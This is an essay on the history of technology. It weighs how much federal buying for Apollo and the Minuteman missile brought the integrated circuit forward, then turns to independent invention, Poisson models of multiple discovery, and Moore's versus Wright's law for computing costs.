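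None of these programmes had a place for the integrated circuit. Once Kilby's device was public, the Air Force gave TI a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits, but kept funding molecular electronics. An Air Force report later described the integrated circuit as the first practical result of the molecular programme. That is hard to accept, because Kilby's chip copied an ordinary circuit part by part, which molecular electronics was supposed to make unnecessary. The Air Force can more plausibly claim to have changed its mind quickly. The Army spent more than twenty times the value of the TI contract on Micro-Module, which had no lasting result.

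Slomovic defends the failures, arguing that trying several approaches raised the odds that one would work and showed industry that the military wanted small circuits. The second argument has better support. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that led TI to spend its own money on a product that would meet military needs. Noyce estimated in 1964 that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending on integrated circuits, much of it by companies.

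"Company-funded" also needs a qualification in Fairchild's case. The firm's first order, in July 1958, was for a hundred silicon transistors that IBM needed for an Air Force bomber. They were $150 each, thirty times the price of germanium ones. Fairchild then won a contract to supply transistors for the guidance system of the first Minuteman missile, and Charlie Sporck, a Fairchild manager, called the missile programme "a godsend for us". FedTech's *How the Government Helped Spur the Microchip Industry* (2018) reports that the transistors were fragile and often failed in laboratory tests, so Fairchild had to fix them quickly. Hoerni had already been working on his oxide layer for more than a year, and it solved the problem. A military requirement therefore pushed Fairchild to adopt the process that made Noyce's chip possible, although Hoerni had the idea before the failures.

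Federal agencies bought 39 percent of all American semiconductor devices in 1958 and 48 percent in 1960. Without the missile programmes, Fairchild might have been smaller in 1959 or might have adopted the planar process later. As with IBM's 701, looking only at research contracts would miss the effect of government purchases.

### How Apollo and Minuteman came to use chips

Eldon Hall designed guidance computers at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory. In 1959 he met Kilby, and TI agreed to sell the Navy 64 circuits at $1,000 each so that Hall could try them in the computer for the Navy's Polaris missile. TI was still making the circuits by hand and had other priorities, so it did not deliver them until 1962, too late for Polaris.

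NASA had by then hired the laboratory to build the guidance system for the Apollo Moon flights. Hall's team first designed a computer with transistors and magnetic cores, which filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets. On 27 February 1962 the laboratory ordered 100 Fairchild logic gates, circuits that each carry out one elementary logical step, at $43.50 each. They arrived within days. In April it ordered 200 more, at $29.10 each, and five weeks later a thousand. EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024), which draws on Hall's writings, lists these orders and says that in December 1962 Hall recommended switching to chips. One of his engineers had worked out that chips would make the computer two and a half times as fast, as well as smaller and lighter. NASA agreed, although rival computer makers objected that nobody had proved chips reliable.

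NASA responded to the objection by making the laboratory inspect suppliers' factories and put the circuits through a long qualification programme. Hall also built the computer's logic from a single type of gate. This wasted part of each chip's capacity but let his team test one component in very large numbers and trust the results.

Fairchild could not keep up at first. One long, very hot step in its process damaged the silicon and spoiled most of the output. Ed Porter, a technician still studying for his engineering degree, suggested growing an extra layer of silicon on the wafer, a method others had recently developed for transistors. The share of good chips rose more than 25-fold. Fairchild went on to make most of the roughly 200,000 circuits for the first version of the Apollo guidance computer, at an average of $20 to $30 each. The second version used another 800,000, mostly from Philco-Ford.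 It flew on all the manned missions, and no Apollo guidance computer failed in flight.

The Air Force chose chips for the Minuteman II missile at about the same time as NASA chose them for Apollo. According to War on the Rocks, it had paid TI to build two equivalent computers, one with about 9,000 separate components and one with 587 integrated circuits. Weight mattered as well as reliability, because a missile may need a ton of fuel for each pound it carries. TI won a contract for 13 custom circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Platzek and Kilby (1964) concluded in *Minuteman integrated circuits* that such custom work required the computer designers and chip designers to work as one close team.

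A Minuteman II held more than 2,000 TI circuits, according to the DeGolyer Library's *Defense Technology*. At that rate, a hundred missiles used as many chips as all the first-version Apollo computers. This helps reconcile two claims about which programme used more chips. The Computer History Museum calls Apollo the largest user through 1965, while the standards body JEDEC says Minuteman II had become the largest single consumer by 1965. Apollo led in the early years, and the missile overtook it once production began.

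### Who bought the chips

The standard figures for American chip sales cover 1962 to 1968. The last column comes from subtracting federal purchases from the total.

| Year | All sales ($ million) | For federal agencies ($ million) | Federal share | Everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
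| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Slomovic and Mowery both took these shares from the economist Richard Levin, who in 1982 took them from a 1971 book by another economist, John Tilton. The totals come from the yearbook of the Electronic Industries Association. The federal part, which Tilton worked out from a Commerce Department tabulation of shipments, includes chips that went into equipment for NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and other civilian agencies as well as the military. His federal figures for 1962 to 1964 are his own estimates, so they are less certain than the later ones. The many books and articles that repeat the series all rely on his calculation.

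*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), an AI policy paper by prominent computer scientists and policy specialists, puts the 1965 share at over 95 percent for Apollo and Minuteman alone. That can't be right if Tilton's figure of 72 percent for all federal agencies together is even roughly correct. The higher figure does fit 1963, and it matches Noyce's expectation in mid-1964 that military and space uses would take over 95 percent of that year's chips. Someone probably moved an earlier number forward by a year or two. The total of $79 million looks sound, because Electronics World (1965) reported late that year that independent forecasters expected sales of $80 million to $90 million.

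Another table in Mowery's chapter, drawn from different authors, puts the government share in 1965 at 55 percent of the same $79 million, with computer makers taking 35 percent. The figures probably differ because a chip in a military computer can count under either heading. Tilton counted by who the equipment was for, which is the better measure of federal demand. *The Role of the Department of Defense in the Development of Integrated Circuits*, a 1977 study by Norman Asher and Leland Strom, is the source for the 1965 and 1970 points in Mowery's chart of the military share of chip sales. That chart leaves out purchases by civilian agencies such as NASA, so Tilton's 72 percent remains the better figure for 1965.

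Laws says Apollo alone consumed 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, while EEJournal says 40 percent at one point. Apollo's 200,000 circuits cost $4 million to $6 million, at $20 to $30 each. Even if NASA's contractors had bought them all in 1963, that would have been at most 38 percent of that year's sales, and Fairchild shipped about half of them in 1964. If the 60 percent figure is right, it must be a share of the number of chips, not of their dollar value.

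### The case that the buying brought chips forward

Federal agencies bought chips when private customers would not, and by the end of 1964 they had bought nearly nine tenths of all chips sold, measured in dollars. No commercial computer in production in 1963 used chips. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against chips for its System/360 computers and made its own hybrid circuits, which combined separate small parts on one base. An electronics trade magazine wrote in October 1960 that size was not the main problem in missiles and spacecraft.

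A government agency could ignore the price of chips when the alternative was worse. Hall's computer, for example, would not fit in the spacecraft without them. The Air Force bought chips and, according to *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* in American Affairs, also largely paid for TI's first advanced chip factory in 1961. Large orders let firms learn by producing, which lowered their costs, though economists dispute by how much.

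The orders also exposed problems early. Fairchild's yields had been good enough for small quantities and became a crisis only with the Apollo orders. Porter's fix used a known technique, so Fairchild would presumably have found it whenever demand rose, and Apollo brought that forward to 1963.

Apollo's test results were also useful to other buyers. By mid-1964 the circuits in its computers had run for 19 million hours with two failures, one of them caused by moving the computer. Fairchild had a longer record from its own life tests, 33 million hours with eight failures, so other buyers would have had some evidence without NASA. Apollo added evidence from a customer using the chips in a working computer. Laws lists the credibility that chips gained from Apollo, falling prices and better products as reasons for the boom of the mid-1960s. The order of events fits this account, but it would also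 fit if lower prices were the main cause.

### The case that it mostly steered them

Fairchild had chips for sale in March 1961, two months before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, and a complete family of them by that autumn. It was delivering from stock before Hall recommended chips to NASA, and it cut its price by a third between the laboratory's first and second orders. Lionel Kattner, who helped make the first planar chip work, left Fairchild in July 1961 to found Signetics, the first company devoted to integrated circuits. Investors and engineers were backing chips well before either of the big programmes had chosen them, though they may have been expecting military sales.

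Civilian demand was close behind. The computer industry used more than a billion separate components in 1963, so its manufacturers had the same problem with wiring and joints as the Air Force. By mid-1964 all the manufacturers were exploring chips, and most people in the industry expected commercial machines to use them by the end of 1965. Semiconductor firms were quoting about $3 for a simple gate in quantities near 100,000. At that price, a computer with chips would cost less than one without. Burroughs planned to buy 20 million circuits from Fairchild for its B2500 computers, about twenty times as many as both versions of the Apollo computer used.

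Government purchases also steered work in particular directions. TI's 13 Minuteman circuits were custom designs for one computer. Apollo's designers chose a type of gate that Fairchild soon lost interest in making, and Philco-Ford kept producing the obsolete part on a dedicated line until after the programme ended. Military buyers wanted chips that worked across a wide range of temperatures, which office computers didn't need.

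Engineers and factory capacity were scarce throughout. Jay Last left Fairchild in early 1961 after a quarrel about how much of its resources should go to chips, and took Hoerni with him. RCA's engineers could not work on better projects while they were working on Micro-Module. By the mid-1960s, government projects were losing the competition for capacity, and the leading firms were turning down Apollo work because commercial customers were more attractive and less demanding.

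### Checking the dates

Each case explains some of the record. The redirection case fits 1965 and after, when private demand was growing so fast that the government hardly affected the pace. Noyce, a leading manufacturer, underestimated civilian demand. In 1964 he thought military and space uses might still take up to 55 percent of chips in 1970, but their share was below half by 1967.

The idea that military orders merely displaced civilian ones fits 1962 to 1964 much less well. Fairchild had advertised its chips in the trade press from 1961, and for three years private companies bought almost none. If they had been ready to buy, there should be signs of their unfilled orders. Laws describes a shortage during 1963, but the customer waiting for chips was Apollo.

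All buyers together had spent $61 million on chips by the end of 1964. Civilian buyers alone reached that total in about the middle of 1966. If production experience made chips cheap, and if civilians had bought exactly as they did even without government buyers, this rough calculation suggests the industry would have been delayed by about a year and a half.

Both assumptions are wrong. Without the earlier federal orders, civilians would have faced higher prices and bought less, which would have lengthened the delay. Two other effects would have shortened it. Prices were falling, so civilian buyers in 1966 got more chips per dollar than the government did in 1963, and firms with no military customers would have tried harder to find private ones. These corrections could easily be as large as the original estimate.

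Published guesses range more widely. An EEJournal article suggests that without Hall and NASA the chip's rise might have come up to a decade later. Slomovic says that government involvement brought the industry forward by a few years at best, because telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed chips anyway. A decade is hard to defend, because computer makers who spent tens of millions of dollars on chips in 1966 would have had to put up with a billion separate components a year until the mid-1970s. Two or three years is more plausible for the widespread use of chips. The purchases of the 1960s made no difference to the date of the invention itself, since Kilby and Noyce had finished by 1959. Any shift in that date has to come from the military transistor market of the 1950s, and nobody has measured that market's effect on it.

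Slomovic doubts the question because she thinks chips made for missiles led firms to look for civilian uses, and civilian uses led firms to make better chips. That makes the size of the shift hard to estimate, but it doesn't mean there was no shift. By 1971, when Intel sold the first microprocessor, the government was neither paying for the research nor buying the first units. Makers of electronic calculators had prompted the work.

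### Buying compared with antitrust and patents

Mowery thinks that purchases and research money explain only part of what happened, and that antitrust and patent policy were also essential. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, owned Bell Labs and therefore the main transistor patents. In his account, the Justice Department's 1949 suit to break up the company made AT&T reluctant to start a transistor business or charge high licence fees, because either might have drawn attention to its market power.

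The armed services also wanted the technology to spread. In September 1951 about 300 people from industry, the military and universities attended a symposium on transistors at Bell Labs, and the military had 3,000 copies of the proceedings distributed at public expense. In 1952 companies that had paid a $25,000 licence fee could learn how to make transistors. When the lawsuit ended in 1956, AT&T agreed to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, in exchange for access to the licensees' patents.

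Military purchasing then helped the firms that entered the industry. In 1959 new companies such as TI and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts, but they made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. Most research money went to established electronics firms, while the military bought from whoever had the best product. It also insisted on a second source, meaning another American company able to make an identical part, so that problems at one factory would not delay a missile. Suppliers therefore had to share designs and some manufacturing knowledge with their rivals. This spread know-how between firms, as when Philco made Apollo chips under an agreement with Fairchild.

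Mowery's argument explains why the United States had many specialised chip firms competing with each other, while large electronics companies dominated in Europe and Japan. But Mowery doesn't estimate how much later chips would have come without any one of the policies. The antitrust suit may still have affected the timing more than Apollo did, though it cost the government almost nothing by comparison. TI and Fairchild both built on the transistor, and if Bell had kept its patents to itself, it could have delayed them before they had anything to sell to the Air Force.

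Other scholars give the military more of the credit. The economist Vernon Ruttan argues that defence research and procurement were a major source of commercial technology in many industries, and Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, describes the American military as an active entrepreneur in small circuits from 1940 to 1965. Brock says the military identified obstacles in assembly, reliability, cost and size, then worked to overcome them. That description fits the requirements the military set better than the designs it paid for.

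The government tried again in 1980, when the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, with a budget of about $200 million over six years. It took ten years and cost nearly $900 million, and Mowery says it failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while it was still running, noted that firms outside the programme were developing similar chips on their own. In 1962 the government had been the entire market, and its orders determined which chips firms made. By the 1980s commercial customers dominated the market, and the government had far less influence even though it spent much more.

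## Independent inventors and other countries

To judge whether somebody else would have invented the first chips, historians look for a second inventor, because sales figures only show who bought them. The German engineer Hans von Ohain and the British engineer Frank Whittle, for example, developed jet engines independently. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on technological inevitability (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), dates von Ohain's first engine run to March 1937 and Whittle's to April.

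Without von Ohain, the world would still have had a running jet engine about a month later, built by Whittle. The gap between two independent inventors is therefore an upper limit on how much the first one sped up the invention. This limit depends on the milestone. For jet flight it is 21 months, since von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941.

### What a second inventor proves

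When two laboratories independently build similar machines, the time between them limits how much the first laboratory could have sped up progress. Colossus began work in February 1944 and ENIAC in December 1945, so losing Colossus would have delayed the first large electronic calculating machine by at most 22 months. But this gap doesn't measure the effect of anything both laboratories depended on. Governments funded both machines for the Second World War, so a counterfactual without the war would lose ENIAC as well as Colossus.

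Some shared causes are harder to spot. Wynn-Williams, whose particle counters inspired NCR's calculator in Dayton, also built the counters for Heath Robinson during the war, so Dayton and Bletchley Park were not fully separate origins of electronic counting. Flamm notes in *Military Roots* that the American, British, German and French governments all sponsored radar research in the 1930s, so engineers in all four countries learned to handle fast pulses at about the same time and at public expense.

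Sometimes the second inventor copied the first. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to exclude such cases in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. He took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and found independent parallel efforts for 105 of them. In 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close, and in the other 33 the rivals had only described a workable idea or had tried and failed.

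Only the 72 can give a limit on delay. Potter's looser group includes the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, when nobody could have made materials pure enough to build it. Inventors can also apply for a patent before their invention works, even when a working version soon follows. The legal scholar Mark Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Alexander Graham Bell had not got his telephone to work when he applied for his patent, on the same day as Elisha Gray.

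A working device may also have no effect on later technology. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is building a timeline of more than 1,500 technologies, asks when to date the light-emitting diode. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had one working in 1927, American firms reinvented it in 1962, and practical displays followed in 1968. If the reinventors knew nothing of Losev, the two inventions were independent and 35 years apart, a far longer gap than is usual in lists of independent inventions.

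### How many coincidences chance would produce

The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases of independent discovery, which he called multiples, and concluded that they were the normal pattern. In 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that singletons, discoveries that only one person ever made, were the ones that needed explaining. Brooke, a historian of science, summarises Merton's explanation as the idea that singletons are "forestalled multiples", meaning that other people were on the way to the same discovery but stopped when they heard the news.

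That is often true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any singleton can count as an interrupted multiple. Merton, the scholar most associated with inevitability, saw a limit to it. He wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians know who made a discovery but rarely how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders decided that duplication was wasteful and paid only one team, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval." In other words, funding decisions might shift the timeline.

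The historian Derek de Solla Price asked how many multiples blind luck would produce. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples on it, each grabbing one at random. Some apples get several hands, and some get none. If the average is m hands per apple, the share with exactly k hands is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Here m is 1, and the results compare with Merton's cases as follows:

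| Independent finders | Expected by chance, out of 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | cannot be known |
| One | 368 | not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

Both columns contain 264 multiples, but that match depends on the size of the tree, since 2,000 apples and 2,000 men would give twice as many. The real test is how the multiples divide by number of finders, and chance predicts this well for up to four. So a long list of multiples doesn't show that each discovery was bound to be made when it was. The same random process also leaves more than a third of the apples unpicked.

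The psychologist Dean Simonton defended the chance interpretation and spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples, but several different mechanisms fit such data. Computer simulations can let researchers hear of each other's successes and failures, or make some discoveries easier than others, and still produce the same distribution of discoveries made two or three times. The simulations differ in how many discoveries nobody makes, which is the number needed for a counterfactual. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the simple Poisson model ignores communication, because one published discovery makes a second less likely. If so, lists of multiples understate how many other researchers would have made the same discoveries, particularly in fields where news travels fast.

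The bottom row of the table shows more heavily repeated discoveries than chance predicts. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess in Merton's list, Simonton's list, a database of protein structures and their own set of breakthrough papers. They built that set by looking for papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, and that funding shapes how and when they come.

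Their evidence for inevitability is weaker than their evidence against the Poisson model. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's double helix with Franklin and Gosling's paper of the same year, but Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory, and the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. A simpler explanation for the excess is that some problems attract many more people than others.

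Crowding makes a large difference even in Price's orchard. With an average of half a hand per apple, people find 39 percent of the apples, and 23 percent of those found have a backup finder. The figures rise to 63 and 42 percent with one hand per apple, and to 95 and 84 percent with three. Government money that puts more teams on a neglected problem can therefore bring a discovery forward by a long way, but it does little for a problem that many teams already work on.

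Simultaneous discovery appears far less common in surveys that start from all discoveries than in those that start from a list of famous cases. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers have a simultaneous rival. One of his sources covers nearly every protein structure that biologists solved between 1999 and 2017, and more than one team worked on 2.9 percent of them. Formal disputes over who invented first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patent applications.

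Clancy turns these rates into waiting times. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, then more likely than not, nobody will have done so after twenty years. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years falls to 12 percent, but the typical wait is still between six and seven years. An idea that someone else would very likely publish eventually can therefore still be delayed for years. A typical wait of six months would require a yearly chance of about 75 percent.

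Important problems attract more people, which explains why Potter's famous inventions have so many independent inventors. In Clancy's protein data, the most popular group of structures drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some of those and still has a high rate of independent invention, though he calls this weak evidence.

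The invention of the electronic computer was more fragile than that of the transistor. Experts advised the Army against ENIAC, and few people outside a handful of laboratories wanted such a machine in 1940, but telephone companies had known for years that they wanted something better than the vacuum tube.

### The transistor

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got a piece of germanium to amplify a signal at Bell Labs on 16 December 1947. Two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, were developing germanium devices for French telecommunications at a French Westinghouse company near Paris. Mataré later said that he had reliable amplification by about June 1948. Bell Labs announced its device on 30 June.

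Mataré's date puts the gap at six months. The patent applications (17 June and 13 August 1948) were two months apart, and the public announcements nearly eleven, because the French did not show their "transistron" to the press until May 1949. The six-month figure relies on Mataré's memory, and the French application came six weeks after Bell's announcement. Still, Mataré had good reason to look in the right place, because he had noticed while working on German radar during the war that two metal contacts on one crystal could affect each other.

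That history also makes the Paris group poor evidence about how much government mattered. Vacuum tubes could not detect the very short radio waves that the best wartime radar used, but crystals could, so both sides funded work on purer germanium and silicon. Bell Labs drew on the American work, including research at Purdue University, where physicists had come close to discovering the effect behind the transistor. The transistor would probably have been invented in 1948 even without Bell Labs, but these dates don't show what would have happened without wartime radar research.

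Inventing the transistor in a French laboratory would not have been enough to create an industry. Bell Labs developed the junction transistor, which was easier to manufacture in quantity, and taught its licensees how to make it. French officials lost interest, and by 1952 both physicists were working in West Germany. The six-month limit applies to the first working device, but the delay to cheap transistors could have been several times longer.

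### The chip

The integrated circuit had four claimants, and the gaps between them vary with what one counts:

| Person | Step | Date | Months from Kilby's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Dummer, British radar establishment | Proposes circuits in a solid block, without wires | May 1952 | 76 before |
| Jack Kilby, Texas Instruments | Working circuit on one piece of germanium | September 1958 | 0 |
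| Robert Noyce, Fairchild | Describes the idea in his notebook | January 1959 | 4 after |
| Kurt Lehovec, Sprague Electric | Applies for a patent on isolating the parts | April 1959 | 7 after |
| Robert Noyce, Fairchild | Applies for a patent | July 1959 | 10 after |
| Noyce's colleagues at Fairchild | Working chip of his design | September 1960 | 24 after |

Dummer had the idea for the chip more than six years before anyone built one. His attempts to have one made failed, and the British government gave the work little money. His case shows that the idea was available early but did not make the chip arrive any sooner.

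Kilby, Noyce and Lehovec each invented something different. Kilby put all the parts on one piece of semiconductor, Noyce connected them without separate wires, and Lehovec used back-to-back junctions to stop currents leaking between them. A modern chip needs all three inventions, so each man's work partly complemented the others' and only partly substituted for it. Noyce wrote down his idea before Texas Instruments announced Kilby's, so losing Kilby would have delayed the idea by at most a few months and a working circuit by at most two years.

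The effect of losing Fairchild is harder to assess. Noyce's design depended on Hoerni's planar process, and Hoerni has no well-known rival, although Bell Labs had published work on protecting silicon with oxide. A list of inventions made independently by more than one person includes the chip as a textbook case, because of Kilby and Noyce, but leaves out the process that made it manufacturable, because that had one inventor. All these people also worked for firms or laboratories that served the military, which needed small, reliable circuits.

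### Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union

One country's history may show what another would have done with different funding. Germany is the most tempting comparison, because Zuse had a working programmable relay machine, the Z3, by 1941. During the war he and Schreyer proposed an electronic successor with well over a thousand tubes, which they expected to take about two years. Officials turned it down because they thought Germany would have won by then. The first German electronic computer, at Göttingen, ran in 1952, about seven years after ENIAC.

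The refusal explains only part of the seven years. Bombing destroyed the Z3, the Allies restricted German research after 1945, and Schreyer emigrated to Brazil. Still, the German case shows that war alone was not enough to secure government support. The war led the American Army to back a slow, uncertain project, but German officials rejected one because they were planning for a short war.

Britain is the opposite case. It had Colossus, and in June 1948 a computer at Manchester became the first to run a program from its own electronic memory. A chain of tea shops built one of the first business computers for its own offices. By the 1960s IBM was outselling the British firms, and in 1968 the government backed a merger of the main survivors. Part of the difference was that the American military bought far more machines. IBM also had a home market several times as large, and thousands of customers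 renting its punched-card equipment whom it could move on to computers. British firms divided a small market among many incompatible models.

Britain's decline in computing did not delay the computer, since British customers could buy American ones. A country can fall years behind without delaying the technology worldwide, so national rankings are a poor guide to timeline shifts.

The Soviet Union spent heavily on computers, mostly for military reasons. Sergei Lebedev had a small electronic computer running in Kiev around the end of 1950, and his next, the BESM, was among the fastest in Europe. At the end of 1967 the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. By then rival ministries had produced machines that could not run each other's programs, components were unreliable, and customers could not switch suppliers. Copying IBM also offered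 access to a large stock of existing software. The copies began to appear in the early 1970s.

None of the three countries clearly shows how computing would have developed without American work, because engineers in all three could build on that work once the Army had shown ENIAC to the press and the EDVAC plan had circulated. Periods when communication broke down offer better comparisons. Clancy describes research finding that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' topics grew further apart each year until the war ended.

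Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War, when the two sides could not easily read each other's work and so explored different things. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions. In computing, however, Soviet managers chose to copy American designs, so the resemblance between Soviet and American computing is not evidence that every country would have arrived at the same design.

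### Is the order fixed?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, draw the strongest conclusion from cases like these. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, because each technology depends on earlier ones and is invented soon after those exist. Besides near-simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, they cite similar developments among peoples who had no contact with each other. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs also had irrigated farms, cities laid out on a grid, the number zero, currency and a tax bureaucracy.

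They accept that societies can restrict some technologies. Nuclear power can be restricted because coal and gas do nearly the same job, and human cloning because it offers nobody a quick advantage. They expect bans to fail when a technology brings large economic or military gains and has no substitute, and they list several bans that did fail. They also estimate that GPT-4 came about two years after the computing power for it became affordable.

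In their view, attempts to block or promote technologies "will only delay the inevitable". They therefore concede that timelines can shift. They don't say how long a delay could last, and their argument doesn't rule out a decade. They also invite readers to join them in hastening automation, which makes sense only if the date can move.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, that the Incas had llamas but no carts, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago calls the determinist answer that everyone eventually got wheels unfalsifiable, because the time window can always be extended. He adds that the Mechanize argument starts with all technologies and later narrows to those with a decisive advantage, which lets its defenders judge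 whether an advantage was decisive by whether the technology arrived.

Drago's claims about the order in which technologies arrive are better supported than his claims about dates. Subsidies made solar and wind power competitive earlier than the market would have, which changed the order in which energy technologies became available. But he also says that the Moon programme produced technologies that might otherwise have taken decades, and he counts its early market for chips among the benefits. For chips in wide use, a gain of two or three years fits the sales record better. He believes that choices such as Google's decision to publish its transformer research, the basis of today's language models, brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have shortened sharply since 2020, but this shows only that the experts were surprised, not what would have happened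 if Google had not published.

Another objection is that rare events can change the course of history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have ended most research for generations. Separate runs of history should diverge if it contains many such moments. This is a good argument against certainty, but it is weaker for ordinary inventions, because others are usually still working on them when one person is lost.

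Independent co-inventors also limit the delay that some policies can cause, but not others. If one country or company holds back, the delay can be no longer than its lead over the next independent developer, which was about six months for the transistor. If an agreement binds every developer, or a shortage affects them all, no rival is left to go ahead, so the gap between rivals does not limit the delay.

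## Price trends and learning curves

Computers and chips became useful mostly because their prices fell quickly, which dates of invention don't show. Kilby's 1958 integrated circuit had little effect until computer makers could buy chips for a few dollars each. Government money could have sped up that fall in price even if it made no difference to the invention. Economists describe such falls with two laws, only one of which implies that a government can lower prices sooner by buying more.

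### Two laws

Moore's law started as an observation about chips. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, dates it to 1965, when Gordon Moore worked at Fairchild. Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. People now use the name for any technology that improves at a steady rate over time. For cost, that means:

cost = c₀ × e^(−a × t)

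Here c₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since the start, and a is the rate at which cost falls. The law doesn't include the number of units sold, so if it is right, a government that doubles its orders gets more chips but doesn't make their cost fall any faster.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the war, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles:

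cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative output, the number of units made so far, which economists also call experience. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Z cuts the cost by 20 percent, which is what Wright found for aircraft. If this law is right, a government can make prices fall sooner by buying early. An order that doubles cumulative output this year also cuts the cost by 20 percent this year, which might have taken several years with private buyers alone.

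The two can be true together, and a combined formula has both terms:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−a × t)

The effect of state buying then depends on how much of the fall comes from b and how much from a.

### Why the two look alike

If a factory's output grows by 50 percent every year, its cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. With Wright's 20 percent learning rate, cost then falls by about 12 percent a year. These costs perfectly fit both Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output. Any mixture of the two fits equally well.

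Real output grows less smoothly than this, but the variation hardly helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Cumulative output is a running total, so one bad year barely changes its path. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) describe in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* how economists who put both a time trend and experience into the same calculation often get very unstable answers.

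Lower prices can also cause higher output, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Suppose a manufacturer learns nothing from experience, and its costs fall 20 percent a year for unrelated reasons. Buyers take 1.5 percent more units for each 1 percent cut in price, and their demand also grows 10 percent a year for other reasons. Output then grows about 40 percent a year. A plot of cost against cumulative output will show cost falling 29 percent with each doubling, although the true learning effect is zero.

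A learning curve drawn from ordinary sales data can't show what a government would gain by buying more, because the data don't separate the effect of volume from the effect of time. This applies to the standard curve for memory chips in the 1970s, which Slomovic reproduces. The price per bit fell to 68 percent of its earlier level with each doubling of volume, but volume was growing as the years passed.

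### Two centuries of calculation

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest price record for computing in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He then calculated each machine's cost per unit of computation from its purchase price, running costs, interest and wear, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

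Nordhaus could not measure computers from every period on the same task, so he joined several measures end to end, which economists call splicing. Up to about 1944 he used addition time, because almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add. For the machines of the next few decades he used formulas that also count multiplication, memory and the length of the numbers a machine can handle. For modern computers he used standard tests that include playing chess and recognising images.

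The cost of calculation fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, a rate too small to distinguish from zero in the data, and by 45 percent a year afterward. These are continuous rates, so 45 percent means that each year's cost is about 36 percent below the last. When the year of the break is estimated from the data, the best fit is 1944.

That date falls during the war, but it is uncertain, partly because the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of an early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three.

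Calculating machines became much faster before they became much cheaper to use. The typical machine of the 1940s was about 90 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900 to 1939, but calculation on it was only three to four times cheaper. Wartime machines were fast but very expensive. Costs fell steeply afterwards, as laboratories and firms built cheaper machines on the same principles.

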